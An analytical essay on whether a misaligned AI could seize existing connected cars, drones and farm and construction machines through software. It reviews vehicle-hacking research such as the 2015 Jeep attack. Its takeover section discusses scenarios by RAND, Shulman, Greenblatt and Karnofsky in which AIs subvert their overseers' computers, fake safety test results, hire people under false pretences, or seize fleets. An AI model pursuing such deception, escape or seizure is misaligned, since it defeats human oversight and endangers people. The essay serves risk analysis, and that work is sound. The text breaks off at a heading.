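# How much physical capability an AI could seize through software: connected cars, drones, and farm and construction machines

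## How software moves cars, drones and working machines

A connected machine is a vehicle or working machine with an onboard computer and a remote data link. Many drones, tractors, excavators, cranes and new cars are connected. Owners use the link to check where a machine is and how it is running, and makers use it to repair faults by sending new software, but it also gives intruders a way in. Security researchers have studied human intruders for well over a decade. A newer worry is that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might seize existing machines instead of building its own. How much either could gain depends on what a message from the internet must pass through before it can move a machine's parts.

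Software moves a machine through actuators, which are parts such as brake pumps, steering motors, rotors and hydraulic valves that turn a signal into motion or force. Each actuator responds to a control unit, a small computer inside the machine that runs one function, such as braking or steering. A modern car has more than 70 control units according to *CAN Disabler* (2026), a paper on protecting the wiring between them, and more than 100 according to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025).

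### From a phone to a door lock

Suppose an owner taps "unlock" in a phone app while the car stands two streets away.

The tap goes first to the fleet server, the maker's or operator's computers that hold accounts, send commands and distribute updates to many machines. The server checks the owner's login and looks up which cars belong to the account. If this check fails, the later steps can all work correctly and still carry out a command from the wrong person. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) covers 649 confirmed flaws, most of them from competitions in China where teams attacked 48 car models. Cloud platforms accounted for 245, more than any other part. Some phone apps tied a command only to the vehicle identification number, which anyone can read through the windscreen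 on many cars.

Next, the mobile network checks that the car's SIM belongs to a subscriber and encrypts the radio link. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan, 2025) examined two Tesla models whose permanent mobile connection carries diagnostics, updates and safety services. It found that a false base station could capture the connection, and that an attacker could inject text messages without the driver noticing. Neither attack is enough to unlock a door. In a careful design, the server and the car also authenticate each other independently of the phone company, so an intruder on the radio link can block a command much more easily than forge one.

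The command arrives at the car's telematics unit, the modem and computer that link the car to its maker or owner. The unit checks that the command came from the maker's server and, if it is well designed, that the command is not a replayed copy of an earlier one. It then translates the command into a message for the car's internal networks.

The message then reaches the gateway, the control unit that decides which messages may pass from one internal network to another. *Process-Mining of Hypertraces* (2026), which concerns mathematical checks on such layouts, places the telematics unit in an internet-facing zone and the more critical control units in an inner zone, with the gateway connecting the two. The gateway's check is fairly crude. It typically compares the type of message and its network of origin with a list. "Unlock" is on the list, but a message that sets brake pressure should not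 be if it comes from the telematics side.

Behind the gateway, most cars still rely on a network called CAN (Controller Area Network), which sends every message to every control unit on the wire. A basic CAN message has no signature or other reliable mark of who sent it. Wang and colleagues note that such networks typically trust all connected devices by default. Some newer cars add a cryptographic code to important messages, but where there is no such code, a control unit will act on any well-formed message, whatever its source.

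Finally, the control unit for the doors checks the message against the state of the car and sends current to the lock motor. This check may be a safety interlock, which blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions hold, whatever command arrives. The inside door handle gives passengers a manual override, a control that lets a person on the spot overrule the software.

### Changing the software instead

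Nothing in that chain steers the car. A maker has no reason to let a phone request a turn, so an ordinary car's fleet server has no steering command for an attacker to steal. Steering and braking commands are generated and carried out inside the car. In the newest kind of car, a control unit near the wheels collects sensor readings, a central computer calculates the braking force, and the control unit converts the result into a signal for the actuator (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles*, 2025). An outsider who wants to insert commands usually has to alter the software on one of these computers.

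The lawful way to change a machine's software from a distance is an over-the-air update, sent through a wireless network. As Sghaier and colleagues describe it, a supplier writes the software, the car maker integrates it and uploads it to a server, and the cars download it. The main defence is code signing, in which the machine checks cryptographically that software comes from the holder of a secret key before installing or running it. Uptane, a widely used standard for vehicle updates, splits the signed information between two servers so that a thief who steals everything on one cannot send out software at will. Hagen and colleagues analyse a different scheme, which also requires each package to be no older than the version it replaces and to work on only one designated vehicle. Neither scheme would help much if the maker's own build system had signed a malicious package, a case Uptane leaves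 out of scope.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets international rules for vehicle software updates. If an update might be unsafe while the car is moving, the maker must show that nobody can drive the car during the update, according to SecureWorld, a security trade site. A car that meets the rule in this way contains software that can keep it parked.

### Drones, tractors and excavators

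Unlike cars, which are designed for a driver in the seat, drones are designed to be controlled remotely with nobody aboard. The central computer, or flight controller, reads motion sensors and a satellite position and corrects the speed of each rotor many times a second, which no human pilot could do by hand. The pilot moves a stick or draws a route on a ground station, which may be a handheld controller or a laptop, and a radio link carries the command to the aircraft. On small drones that link usually reaches a few kilometres. A charging dock, a weatherproof box in which the drone lands and recharges, removes this limit because it has its own internet connection, so a person or program on another continent can launch the drone. The main safeguards against misuse are then the pairing between radio and aircraft and the login on the fleet server. Nobody is aboard to take over the controls,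 but most small drones run out of battery within an hour, and many return to base or land by themselves when the link drops.

A tractor with automatic steering uses a satellite receiver and correction signals to fix its position to within a few centimetres. A control unit compares that position with a planned line across the field and works a steering motor or hydraulic valve to bring the tractor back to the line. Other electronics control the implement behind it, for example by lifting a plough, opening sections of a sprayer or setting the seed rate. The fleet server typically supplies maps, lines and work plans and collects data, but it need not send live steering commands. An intruder who moved the planned line would still redirect the tractor, at least until the driver noticed and turned the wheel, which on most such systems returns control to the driver.

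Regulation covers working machines less consistently than cars. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a British regulator's guide from May 2026, lists agricultural vehicles under the UN rule on software updates but not under the companion rule on cyber security. Mobile cranes come under both.

A remotely operated excavator or crane has two communication links. The control link carries the operator's lever movements from a waist-worn box or a console with screens to a receiver on the machine, where control units operate hydraulic valves or electric winches. This link is often a short-range radio paired with a single machine, and designers commonly make the machine halt when the signal stops. The telematics link, much like a car's, reports location, fuel and engine hours to the owner, and on some models it can prevent a restart. An intruder who reaches the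 telematics unit through the fleet server therefore doesn't gain access to the control link unless a console on the site network connects the two.

### Four grades of control

The word "hacked" can mean anything from a leaked address to a runaway truck, and much confusion about the subject comes from treating these as the same thing. Hacks can be sorted into four grades.

| Grade | What it allows | Everyday example |
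|---|---|---|
| Read | See the machine's data | An owner finds a parked car on a map |
| Stop | Disable or lock the machine | A hire firm locks a scooter at the end of a rental |
| Trigger | Set off a fixed function | A phone app unlocks a car door |
| Drive | Direct the motion continuously | A pilot flies a drone with two sticks |

The Uptane standard ranks attackers' aims in a similar order, from least to most severe: reading updates, blocking them, making control units fail, and controlling the vehicle.

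Access at one grade does not bring the next, because commands at each grade usually go to a different control unit and pass different checks. The lock motor, for example, has no connection to the steering. Driving, unlike the other grades, also requires the sender to keep watching the road, making decisions and correcting the car, with little delay. A stop command is a single message and works even if the sender sees nothing. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected figures from companies that run driverless vehicles in the United States and found average one-way delays between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about eight metres in that time. An attacker could avoid the delay by installing a driving program in the car, but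 the program would need cameras, a capable computer and a way to send commands to the actuators, which many cars do not offer.

An attacker can sometimes get from one grade to another. Stolen data may include a password that unlocks doors, and a stolen signing key could open every grade at once. Still, most of the flaws that people find are in the lowest grades. Of the 649 flaws collected by Wang and colleagues, 84% could expose private data, while 15 flaws allowed unauthorised unlocking and 10 could lead to a driving accident (one flaw can count under several headings). They classify 38% as "control hijacking", defined as control of critical functions such as steering or braking, but the label also covers whole classes of flaw in the entertainment system, including weak passwords, so 38% is not the share of flaws that let someone drive.

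### Advice and steering

The top levels of the scale are hard to tell apart for driverless taxis and trucks, because their operators employ people who help from a distance. In remote assistance, a person answers the machine's questions or suggests a path while the machine drives itself. In remote driving, a person or program steers, accelerates and brakes directly. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the input goes to the sensing, planning or acting stage of the vehicle's software. Input to sensing or planning is assistance, and only input to the acting stage, on controllers or actuators, is driving. The operator's equipment doesn't determine the category, since a steering wheel might serve only to show the car that a dark patch ahead is a shadow and safe to cross. The paper also describes "remote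 intervention", such as ordering a safe stop or sounding the horn, which corresponds to stop and trigger.

Companies differ in how much remote control they allow. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its design allows no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, and concluded that outsiders cannot drive its trucks remotely either. But leaving out a remote-driving feature does not prove this, because altered software would be another route. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, plainly too few to drive them. Waymo's letter to Markey does mention a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour, though they had used it only in training. Tesla's letter describes the most remote control of the three. As a last resort, its operators can take direct control of a robotaxi moving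 at 2 miles an hour or less, and the car then limits them to 10 miles an hour.

Remote advice can still make a car do the wrong thing. Every company told Markey's office that its vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance, but American accident investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. An intruder posing as an agent would have a level of control between triggering an action and driving the car. They could influence where the car goes, but only within what its own software accepts.

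### One machine or a whole fleet

A weak password on an owner's account exposes one car, while a mistake in a car model's software exposes every car of that model. A break-in at the fleet server may give an attacker access to all of them from one place. Wang and colleagues rated nine of the flaws they found critical, mainly because each affected all the cars of a brand or model, or more than 300,000 vehicles. Four of the nine were in cloud platforms and three were in radio components, a category that includes contactless keys. A flaw in a short-range key can exist in 300,000 cars and still require somebody to stand near each one, which limits an AI with no body more than it limits a car thief.

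Any assessment of whether an AI could hack cars therefore needs to specify which grade of control it would have, over how many machines, for how long, and against what resistance. Drivers can brake, owners can disconnect batteries, makers can take servers offline, and phone companies can cut off SIMs. An AI that could drive a thousand cars for an hour, with nobody able to stop them, would have something closer to a physical force than one that could only unlock a million.

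## The argument that a hostile AI could take over machines already built

An AI system runs on servers, so any account of it taking over the world has to explain how it would gain physical force. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies risks from advanced AI, sought ideas for this step through a post on the internet forum LessWrong, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. The institute wanted ways for an AI to use an internet-connected computer to gain control of substantial physical resources, preferably with technology that ordinary scientists expected within 15 years, and it welcomed partial ideas. The post's example was taking control of a self-driving car from the internet, which could "probably" be useful in some scheme.

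Hardly any self-driving cars existed then, whereas several companies now run fleets of them. The idea is also attractive because, unlike in most takeover stories, the AI could use machines that already exist, such as parked trucks, without having to manufacture its own. A new fighter jet takes more than a decade to get from design to volume production, and an AI with brilliant plans for a better one would still need metal, machine tools and test flights.

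For the argument to work, five things have to be true:

1. **Numbers.** Enough networked machines exist, of kinds that a hostile AI could use.
2. **Motion.** Software can command how they move, as well as reading their data or locking them.
3. **Scale.** An AI could gain that command over many of them at once.
4. **Holding.** It could keep command while people try to take the machines back.
5. **Power.** The result would let the AI get its way, and would not just cause disruption.

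The argument holds only if all five premises are true. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument about 17% (the 70% is only illustrative). Writers on the subject tend to defend one or two premises and take the others for granted. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts part of the argument into a definition. His "powerful AI" has no body but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. That fairly describes a skill, but whether a given excavator will accept a command from the internet also depends on the excavator.

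### An attack on two ports

RAND, an American think tank, has made the fullest case for worrying about robots that other people own. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary equipped with AI. The adversaries it considers range from lone criminals to hostile states and misaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can).

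They combine figures for mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, project them through the 2020s, and find that the total far exceeds the civilian and military workforce of the US federal government. This comparison doesn't establish much, because a total that adds warehouse carts to trucks is a poor measure of force. They note that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner could do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. Their total also leaves out ordinary connected cars, tractors and excavators, most of which are heavier than anything in a warehouse.

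According to Vermeer and colleagues, what an attacker could do with the robots depends on who the attacker is. One person might use a drone to stalk a victim, or hijack a car with a family inside, with less risk of injury or arrest than in person. An organised group could carry out a series of assaults. A state or a misaligned AGI might find a flaw that many robots share and use it to start what the researchers call a robot insurgency.

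In their worked example, robots, driverless vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach by carrying explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Other driverless vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and autonomous locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work within reach of the blast, fire and fumes. The country loses a significant share of its capacity to refine and distribute petroleum, and the attack disrupts a third of its container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow if robots had by then replaced many of the people who knew how to do them, since nobody would trust the robots.

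Some parts of this plan are harder than others. Blocking a highway takes only the power to stop vehicles in the right places, which is one of the lower grades of control. Blocking the railway with autonomous locomotives is harder, because the United States has few of them. The explosives are harder still, because somebody has to obtain and load them, and no car or quadcopter can do that. Vermeer and colleagues' worst cases assume future robots that combine mobility, dexterity and an onboard computer large enough to run an AGI. With today's fleets, the attack would need human accomplices to handle the explosives, its most important step.

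Even if the attack worked, the attacker would have done terrible damage but gained control of only some trucks stuck in traffic. A hostile state could exploit the confusion with its own army, and Vermeer and colleagues list slowing the deployment of American forces among the possible aims. A misaligned AI with no army would need some other way to make people obey it. The scenario is therefore about the scale of an attack and the damage it could do, and it barely addresses how an AI would get from disruption to power. Vermeer and colleagues are also less fatalistic than their title suggests. They think makers could reduce the risk by properly applying existing good practice for securing such machines, and they propose design limits of their own, such as installing updates only over a wired connection.

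### Waiting for people to build the robots

The AI researcher Carl Shulman gave the seizure of machines a smaller role in a takeover when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman starts from the premise that an AI would have plenty of thinking capacity but little equipment. Better software makes every existing chip run faster, whereas a better chip design helps only chips not yet made. For the same reason, an AI that tried to take over early would favour plans that need a lot of knowledge and few physical resources. Shulman's examples are stealing cryptocurrency, designing a pathogen, and breaking into computers, above all those that run and supervise the AI itself.

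An AI that broke into a fleet server would be using knowledge to gain control of physical machines that somebody else had paid for. This looks like the kind of bargain Shulman describes, but it is one only if the machines keep working once their owners stop cooperating.

An AI that could wait might do much better. Shulman argued that if AIs had quietly subverted the computers that were supposed to control them, people would carry on building robots, factories and military hardware, and the takeover would come when a largely automated army disobeyed an order. Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI access to every robot. Shulman replied that AI systems would have designed the robots' software and could have made it vulnerable from the bottom up. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a similar kind of attack in a well-known prize lecture.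 He explained how a doctored compiler (the program that turns source code into software a machine can run) could slip a hidden login into Unix without leaving a trace in the source code.

Shulman also says an AI might not wait, because its developers might replace it with a newer model that has different goals, a rival AI might move first, or somebody might discover the plot.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the most plausible takeover might be one in which humans give the AIs everything they need. The AIs behave well, cure diseases, fake the results of safety tests and do nothing aggressive until their advantage is overwhelming. In a faster variant, which Greenblatt calls a "sudden robot coup", the United States and China each build a vast robot army to keep up with the other, and the armies turn on both. An off switch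 might not help, because it would have to work from a distance, resist tampering and use a signal the robots couldn't block, a combination Greenblatt calls awkward.

In these versions, people make the first three premises true themselves by buying the robots, letting software control them, and letting the same AIs write software for all of them. That makes the argument stronger, but it is now about armies that nobody has built yet rather than the cars and tractors of 2026. Someone can find Greenblatt's coup quite plausible and still think that a hostile AI could do little with today's cars.

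Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is mainly concerned with how AIs could keep control of what they seize. His 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that AIs are no cleverer than people and bases its argument on their number. If training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second, the computers used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel.

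People could still find and switch off the servers running all those copies. So Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need one or more "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories and build robots, drones and other military equipment. Human allies might rent the site for them, or the AIs might fake the records of a company's data centre and use the building without its owner knowing. Karnofsky sees several ways the AIs could then win, including infiltrating computer systems so thoroughly that they can "disable or control most others' equipment".

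Disabling a million vehicles would give an AI only the stop grade of control. This would do damage but gain little for an AI with no machines of its own. It could decide the outcome if the AI already had a working force somewhere, because the other side's trucks would be stuck while the AI's could still move. On Karnofsky's account, then, an AI would seize or lock existing fleets after acquiring a base, not as a substitute for one.

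### Fuel, parts and mechanics

The most serious objection to this argument is that machines need people to keep them running. Critics of fast takeover stories often say that an AI's robots would run down within weeks or months if the human economy stopped supporting them. Seized vehicles would stop even sooner. Small drones would stop first because of their short battery life. A tractor or excavator in steady work needs diesel about once a day, and a driverless taxi needs charging, which usually requires a person to plug it in. Tyres, filters and sensors wear out later. Without its staff, the electricity grid would probably fail within days or weeks, and chargers, phone masts and data centres would then fail too.

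In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, defines a population of AIs as independent of people if it, together with the chips, power stations and robots it depends on, could keep making copies of itself after every human suddenly died. To keep running, the AIs would need swarms of robots to maintain the grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also need mines and chip factories. A later essay in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, applies the same test to farming. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and combine harvesters, but they would fall by 100% if no human could do any farm work, because the machines would sit idle.

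People disagree about how long this dependence will last. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate was 50 years. His doubts were mostly about repair. He argued that a humanoid robot is not much use if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out, and that some jobs need a person in a particular place, such as a certain mine in Chile. He had also seen pavement delivery robots work well six years earlier, and they still were not everywhere. The two hardly disagreed about the present. Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs,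 and Lee did not object.

One answer to the objection is that an AI doesn't have to get rid of anybody. Planned Obsolescence treats self-sufficiency as a condition for killing everyone, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and keep robust control while people still did key physical work. Power station staff would keep coming to work because they and their families need electricity too. This is a good reply, but an AI that depends on a working economy would harm itself by wrecking it, which is what hijacked vehicles do best. The attack on Los Angeles and Long Beach, for example, would cut off the attacker's own supply of spare parts.

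A bolder answer is that an AI could rebuild from scrap. In this scenario, everyone has died and one capable AI is left on a chip wired to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels last for decades, and abandoned houses and data centres are full of chips. The robots could repair each other and together build a third. With nobody to interfere, the AI could take centuries to rebuild. This reasoning has some merit, but it assumes that the humans are already gone and that the robots have usable hands. It doesn't apply to an AI that has taken over 10,000 delivery vans while several billion people are trying to get them back.

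Another reply also depends on time. In 2025 Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* described what a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer, the first author of the port scenario, thought an AI would need to exterminate humanity. It would have to adopt that objective, gain control of key physical systems, win human help while hiding its actions, and be able to carry on without humans. The physical systems the team meant were things like nuclear launch and chemical plants, not cars. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* responds that an AI that had escaped human control would not need to hurry, since it would probably stay out of control and have billions of years to carry out its plans. That may be right about extinction, but it is circular as a defence of the argument about seizing machines, because it assumes people have already lost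 the contest that the holding premise is about.

The supply-chain objection defeats the version of the argument in which an AI seizes the machines now on roads and in fields and uses them to rule. It is much weaker against an AI that waits until robots can maintain robots. It also doesn't rule out an operation that ends within a few hours, before the batteries run down. In that case, the vehicles would serve as a diversion or a roadblock, and the AI would need some other way to hold power.

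### Steps that the stories leave out

Some readers criticised the 2014 request. One called it a request for scary stories and complained that any answer would skip the step that mattered unless the request specified the level of technology and what the AI needs and wants. Several answers did skip that step. The commenter who came closest to discussing vehicles imagined an AI that spreads from computer to computer, steals a software company's signing keys, sends out a malicious update and ends up operating factory robots. The early steps are a recognisable kind of attack, and AI systems have since become much better at finding software flaws. But the commenter mentions the factory robots only briefly, without saying which robots they are, what they make or who brings them parts.

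Shulman accepts that the burden is on those who predict a takeover, and told Patel that if something is likely, it should not be very hard to give a rough, coherent outline of how it could happen. Patel offered the usual defence that a strong chess program will beat you even though you can't predict its moves, and that if you could, you would play as well as it does. Shulman answered that one can still describe in general how good players build up a position.

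The chess comparison is weaker than it looks when applied to machines. A chess program wins within rules that both players know, and no amount of skill lets it move a bishop like a rook. Similarly, a superintelligence cannot steer a car that has no motor on its steering column. A cleverer attacker can find weaknesses that the defenders did not know about, such as a forgotten connection between two networks. This is a real advantage for motion and scale, but it helps much less with power, where the obstacles are fuel, distance and several billion people who would not cooperate.

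The same request drew a comment about Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly ruined about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The commenter pointed out that breaking centrifuges did not give whoever sent the worm useful control, since they could not use it to build a bomb and launch it. Another LessWrong post, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, draws a different lesson. Stuxnet fed false readings to the plant's technicians, and the post describes a scenario in which an AI does this to everyone while it runs the world's systems, until drones and robots attack people who had noticed nothing. Both readings are fair. The false readings show that machines can misbehave for a while before anyone finds out, which supports the holding premise, at least for a process that people watch only through instruments, whereas a driver notices at once when the car turns the wrong way.

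An AI that can cause damage can gain influence by threatening to do so. Another commenter cited a line from the novel *Dune* that whoever can destroy a thing controls it. The commenter had pathogens in mind, and threats against vehicles would be much weaker. An extortionist would probably have to lock some cars first to be believed, which would give the maker evidence for tracing the attack.

### Hiring people instead

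An AI that can steal money can pay people to do physical work, such as driving and refuelling trucks. Shulman suggested that an AI could contact workers or criminals online and hire them under false pretences. Karnofsky's headquarters also depends on human allies. If hiring people is easier than breaking into machines, the five premises could all be true and an AI would still have no good reason to take over machines.

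An AI would also have difficulty hiring people to act for it. Patel noted that someone has to appear in person to open a bank account, and governments can freeze the money later. Shulman conceded that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not build a nation-scale military. People also talk, get suspicious and resign. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, but hoped and expected that the workers would not tolerate it. An AI that hijacked vehicles would not need workers' cooperation, and it could make a thousand vehicles act in the same second.

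A hostile AI would probably use the two methods together. Hired people could do what seized vehicles can't, such as loading cargo, changing a tyre or fitting a device to a machine that has no internet connection. A mixed plan is therefore more credible than one that uses hacking alone, and even complete evidence about remote access can't set an upper limit on what an AI with money and accomplices could do.

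### Which premises can be tested

The claims about numbers, motion and scale can be checked with evidence. Sales and registration data can show how many machines are connected, provided that the count separates them by weight and degree of control, so that vacuum cleaners and trucks are not added together. Engineers can test a given model to find out whether software can control the brakes. Audits of fleet servers can show how many machines a single flaw exposes. Researchers can also test whether an AI could find and use such flaws by itself, in a laboratory copy of the system.

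Researchers can only partly test whether an AI could keep control of machines it had seized. Past attacks and accidental outages show how quickly makers and owners get their machines back, but those were caused by criminals, governments or software bugs, not by an AI that rewrote its attack every few minutes. An exercise with an AI playing the attacker would be a closer test, though no company is likely to volunteer its real fleet.

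Power is the hardest to test because the only full test is the event itself, but parts of it can be measured. Cotra wants researchers to map everything that keeps AI running and to track how many people it still needs, because once that number falls to a few thousand, coerced or willing helpers would be enough. Planned Obsolescence proposes three thresholds for any industry. At "adequacy", machines left alone would still produce something. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the industry more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Farming has not reached adequacy. An operator of driverless taxis could run a small version of the test now by counting everyone who charges, cleans, repairs and rescues its cars in a week, then working out how many cars would still be moving if none of them came to work.

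## Experiments that took control of single road vehicles

Since about 2010, researchers have been testing whether software can command a car's motion. A small team usually picks one model, spends months or years reverse-engineering its software, and then sends commands while someone sits at the wheel. The teams that published almost always managed to control the locks, horn or wipers. Brakes and steering were harder to control, and often responded only under conditions not mentioned in the headlines, such as a low speed or a cable plugged into the dashboard.

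### The first tests, with and without a cable

Research on car security largely began with *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), by Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and a group at the University of California San Diego led by Stefan Savage. They did not name the car, but other researchers believe it was a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. With equipment plugged into the mechanics' diagnostic port, they could falsify the speedometer reading, shut off the engine and interfere with the brakes. Critics replied that anyone who could reach that port could just as easily cut a cable.

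In 2011, the same two groups got in from outside the car. They found usable flaws in the CD player, the Bluetooth connection and the telematics unit, and each flaw let them send any message on the car's internal networks. The telematics flaw mattered most, because they could use it by phoning the car from any distance, without the driver doing or noticing anything. They also took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and sent a single command that worked on both at once. For safety, the command only made the audio systems chime.

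In their most elaborate demonstration, the researchers staged a car theft. Their software unlocked the doors, started the engine and bypassed the immobiliser. Although they had full access to the car's networks, they then used an accomplice to drive it. The accomplice drove only forwards and backwards because the researchers didn't want to break the steering lock.

Another result from 2011 is less famous but may matter more for an attacker that can act only through software. The researchers broke into a popular tool that garages plug into cars to update the cars' software. An intruder on the garage's Wi-Fi could plant malicious software on the tool. Mechanics would then unknowingly provide physical access to every car they connected it to, and the malicious software would infect each one and wait for a set date before doing anything.

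Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller, two American security researchers, returned to wired connections to find out how much of a car's motion an intruder could affect. Their paper, *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units*, reported controlling the steering, braking and acceleration of a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius in some circumstances. Control of the steering was new. It was possible because cars had begun to park themselves and correct their position in a lane, which required the steering control unit to accept commands from the network. Toyota responded that it and the whole industry were focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle, which Valasek and Miller took as a challenge.

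### The Jeep Cherokee

They compared the designs of many models and chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. It had plenty of wireless connections, a simple internal layout, and driver aids that could brake and steer. It was also within their budget.

Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, found that the Jeep's entertainment system accepted commands over the mobile network without any login. Sprint, which owned the network, allowed any device on it to contact any other, so Valasek could reach the Jeep in St Louis from Pittsburgh. An attacker had to be on Sprint's network too, but a cheap Sprint phone was enough. The car only had to be switched on, and the driver did not have to click on anything or pair a phone.

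This first break-in gave them the car's location and control of the radio, fan and screen. To control the car's movement, they had to get past a second chip in the entertainment system, which acted as a gateway to the internal networks. The chip accepted new software without checking who had written it, so they installed their own version. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, thought that code signing on this chip would have made the attack so much harder that the pair would probably have stopped there. A Chinese team, Keen Security Lab, later got past the gateway of a Tesla Model S in the same way, and Tesla then added code signing to the gateway.

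The Jeep's speed limited what the pair could do next. Door locks and indicators respond to ordinary messages that the car's control units send all the time. Shutting off the engine and disabling the brakes required diagnostic messages meant for use in a garage, and most control units ignore those above 5 to 10 miles an hour. Steering had the same limit, because the attackers had to silence the parking-assist system with a diagnostic message before sending their own steering messages. When they first showed the attack in public, they could turn the wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

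In that demonstration, in July 2015, Wired journalist Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep while the two researchers controlled it from a laptop miles away. They turned up the fan and the music, ran the wipers and then cut the transmission on a highway, so the Jeep lost speed in fast traffic. PBS reported that they killed the engine on the highway, but according to the researchers' own paper that command works only at low speeds, and Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* also describes a cut transmission. Greenberg recovered by switching the ignition off and on, then drove to an empty lot to continue. According to his account, quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015), the researchers then disabled the brakes, and the Jeep slid into a ditch while he pumped the pedal.

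On the open road, the researchers' control was limited to stopping the car and triggering some functions in the cabin. This was still dangerous, because a car that loses power in front of a truck can be hit and its occupants killed, even if no attacker is steering it.

In 2016 the pair worked out why the control units rejected their steering and braking commands above 5 miles an hour and found a way around it. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) reports that they could apply the parking brake, interfere with the cruise control, and use the self-parking system to jerk the wheel through 180 degrees while the car was moving. This time, however, they sent the commands from a laptop plugged into the Jeep, which did not have the previous year's patch. SecurityWeek described the method as one for an attacker with physical access.

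Fiat Chrysler argued that the fixes it had already made would have stopped anyone from carrying out the new attack remotely. Miller and Valasek disputed this. Their case is reasonable, since the 2015 attack had shown that a remote intruder could send messages on the same networks, and a new way in would presumably allow the 2016 commands as well. But they did not demonstrate a remote break-in and the 2016 commands in a single attack. Miller wrote in a 2019 article that after further research they could control steering and braking "at speed", which a reader could easily take to mean remotely. In the published experiments, they steered remotely at low speed and through a cable at higher speed.

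### How 1.4 million vehicles came to be recalled

Valasek and Miller told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014. In March 2015 they reported that they could reprogram the gateway chip, and in May they added that the service could be reached over the mobile network as well as the car's Wi-Fi. The company released a patch on 16 July. Wired published Greenberg's article on 21 July, and three days later Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

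Publicity evidently sped up the recall, but the US Department of Transportation had also already been pursuing the company for failing to properly carry out 23 earlier recalls, which covered more than 11 million vehicles.

The recall was so large because many models shared the same entertainment system. Valasek and Miller had scanned Sprint's network for vehicles that responded, and found Dodge sports cars and Ram pickups as well as Jeeps. One session found 2,695 vehicles, of which 21 were repeats. Biologists use repeats like these to estimate how many fish are in a lake, because a second catch with few fish from the first means the lake holds many more. The same formula gave an estimate of about 382,000 vulnerable vehicles, with a range from 292,000 to 471,000. The recall covered about three times the upper figure, and Valasek and Miller later said their estimate had been a bit low.

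The researchers didn't break into the other vehicles, so the scan shows only that the service was listening on them. They pointed out that an infected vehicle could search for others and infect them, since the attack required no action from a driver. They never built such a worm and begged readers not to.

Sprint ended most of the danger on the day of the recall by blocking the traffic the attack depended on. The patch had to be installed in each vehicle separately, but the block protected all of them at once. After that, an attacker had to come within Wi-Fi range of an unpatched car or set up a small phone mast near it. This is a bad precedent for an AI trying to keep control of many cars, because one phone company cut off the remote route to every affected car. However, the attack was public by then, and Sprint knew exactly what to block.

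Detection from inside the car was much worse. Miller recalled attacking the same Jeep hundreds of times and reprogramming its control units tens of times, and its software never sent a report to Chrysler. The attack also left almost no forensic evidence. An intruder who did nothing dramatic might have kept access for a long time.

### The Nissan Leaf

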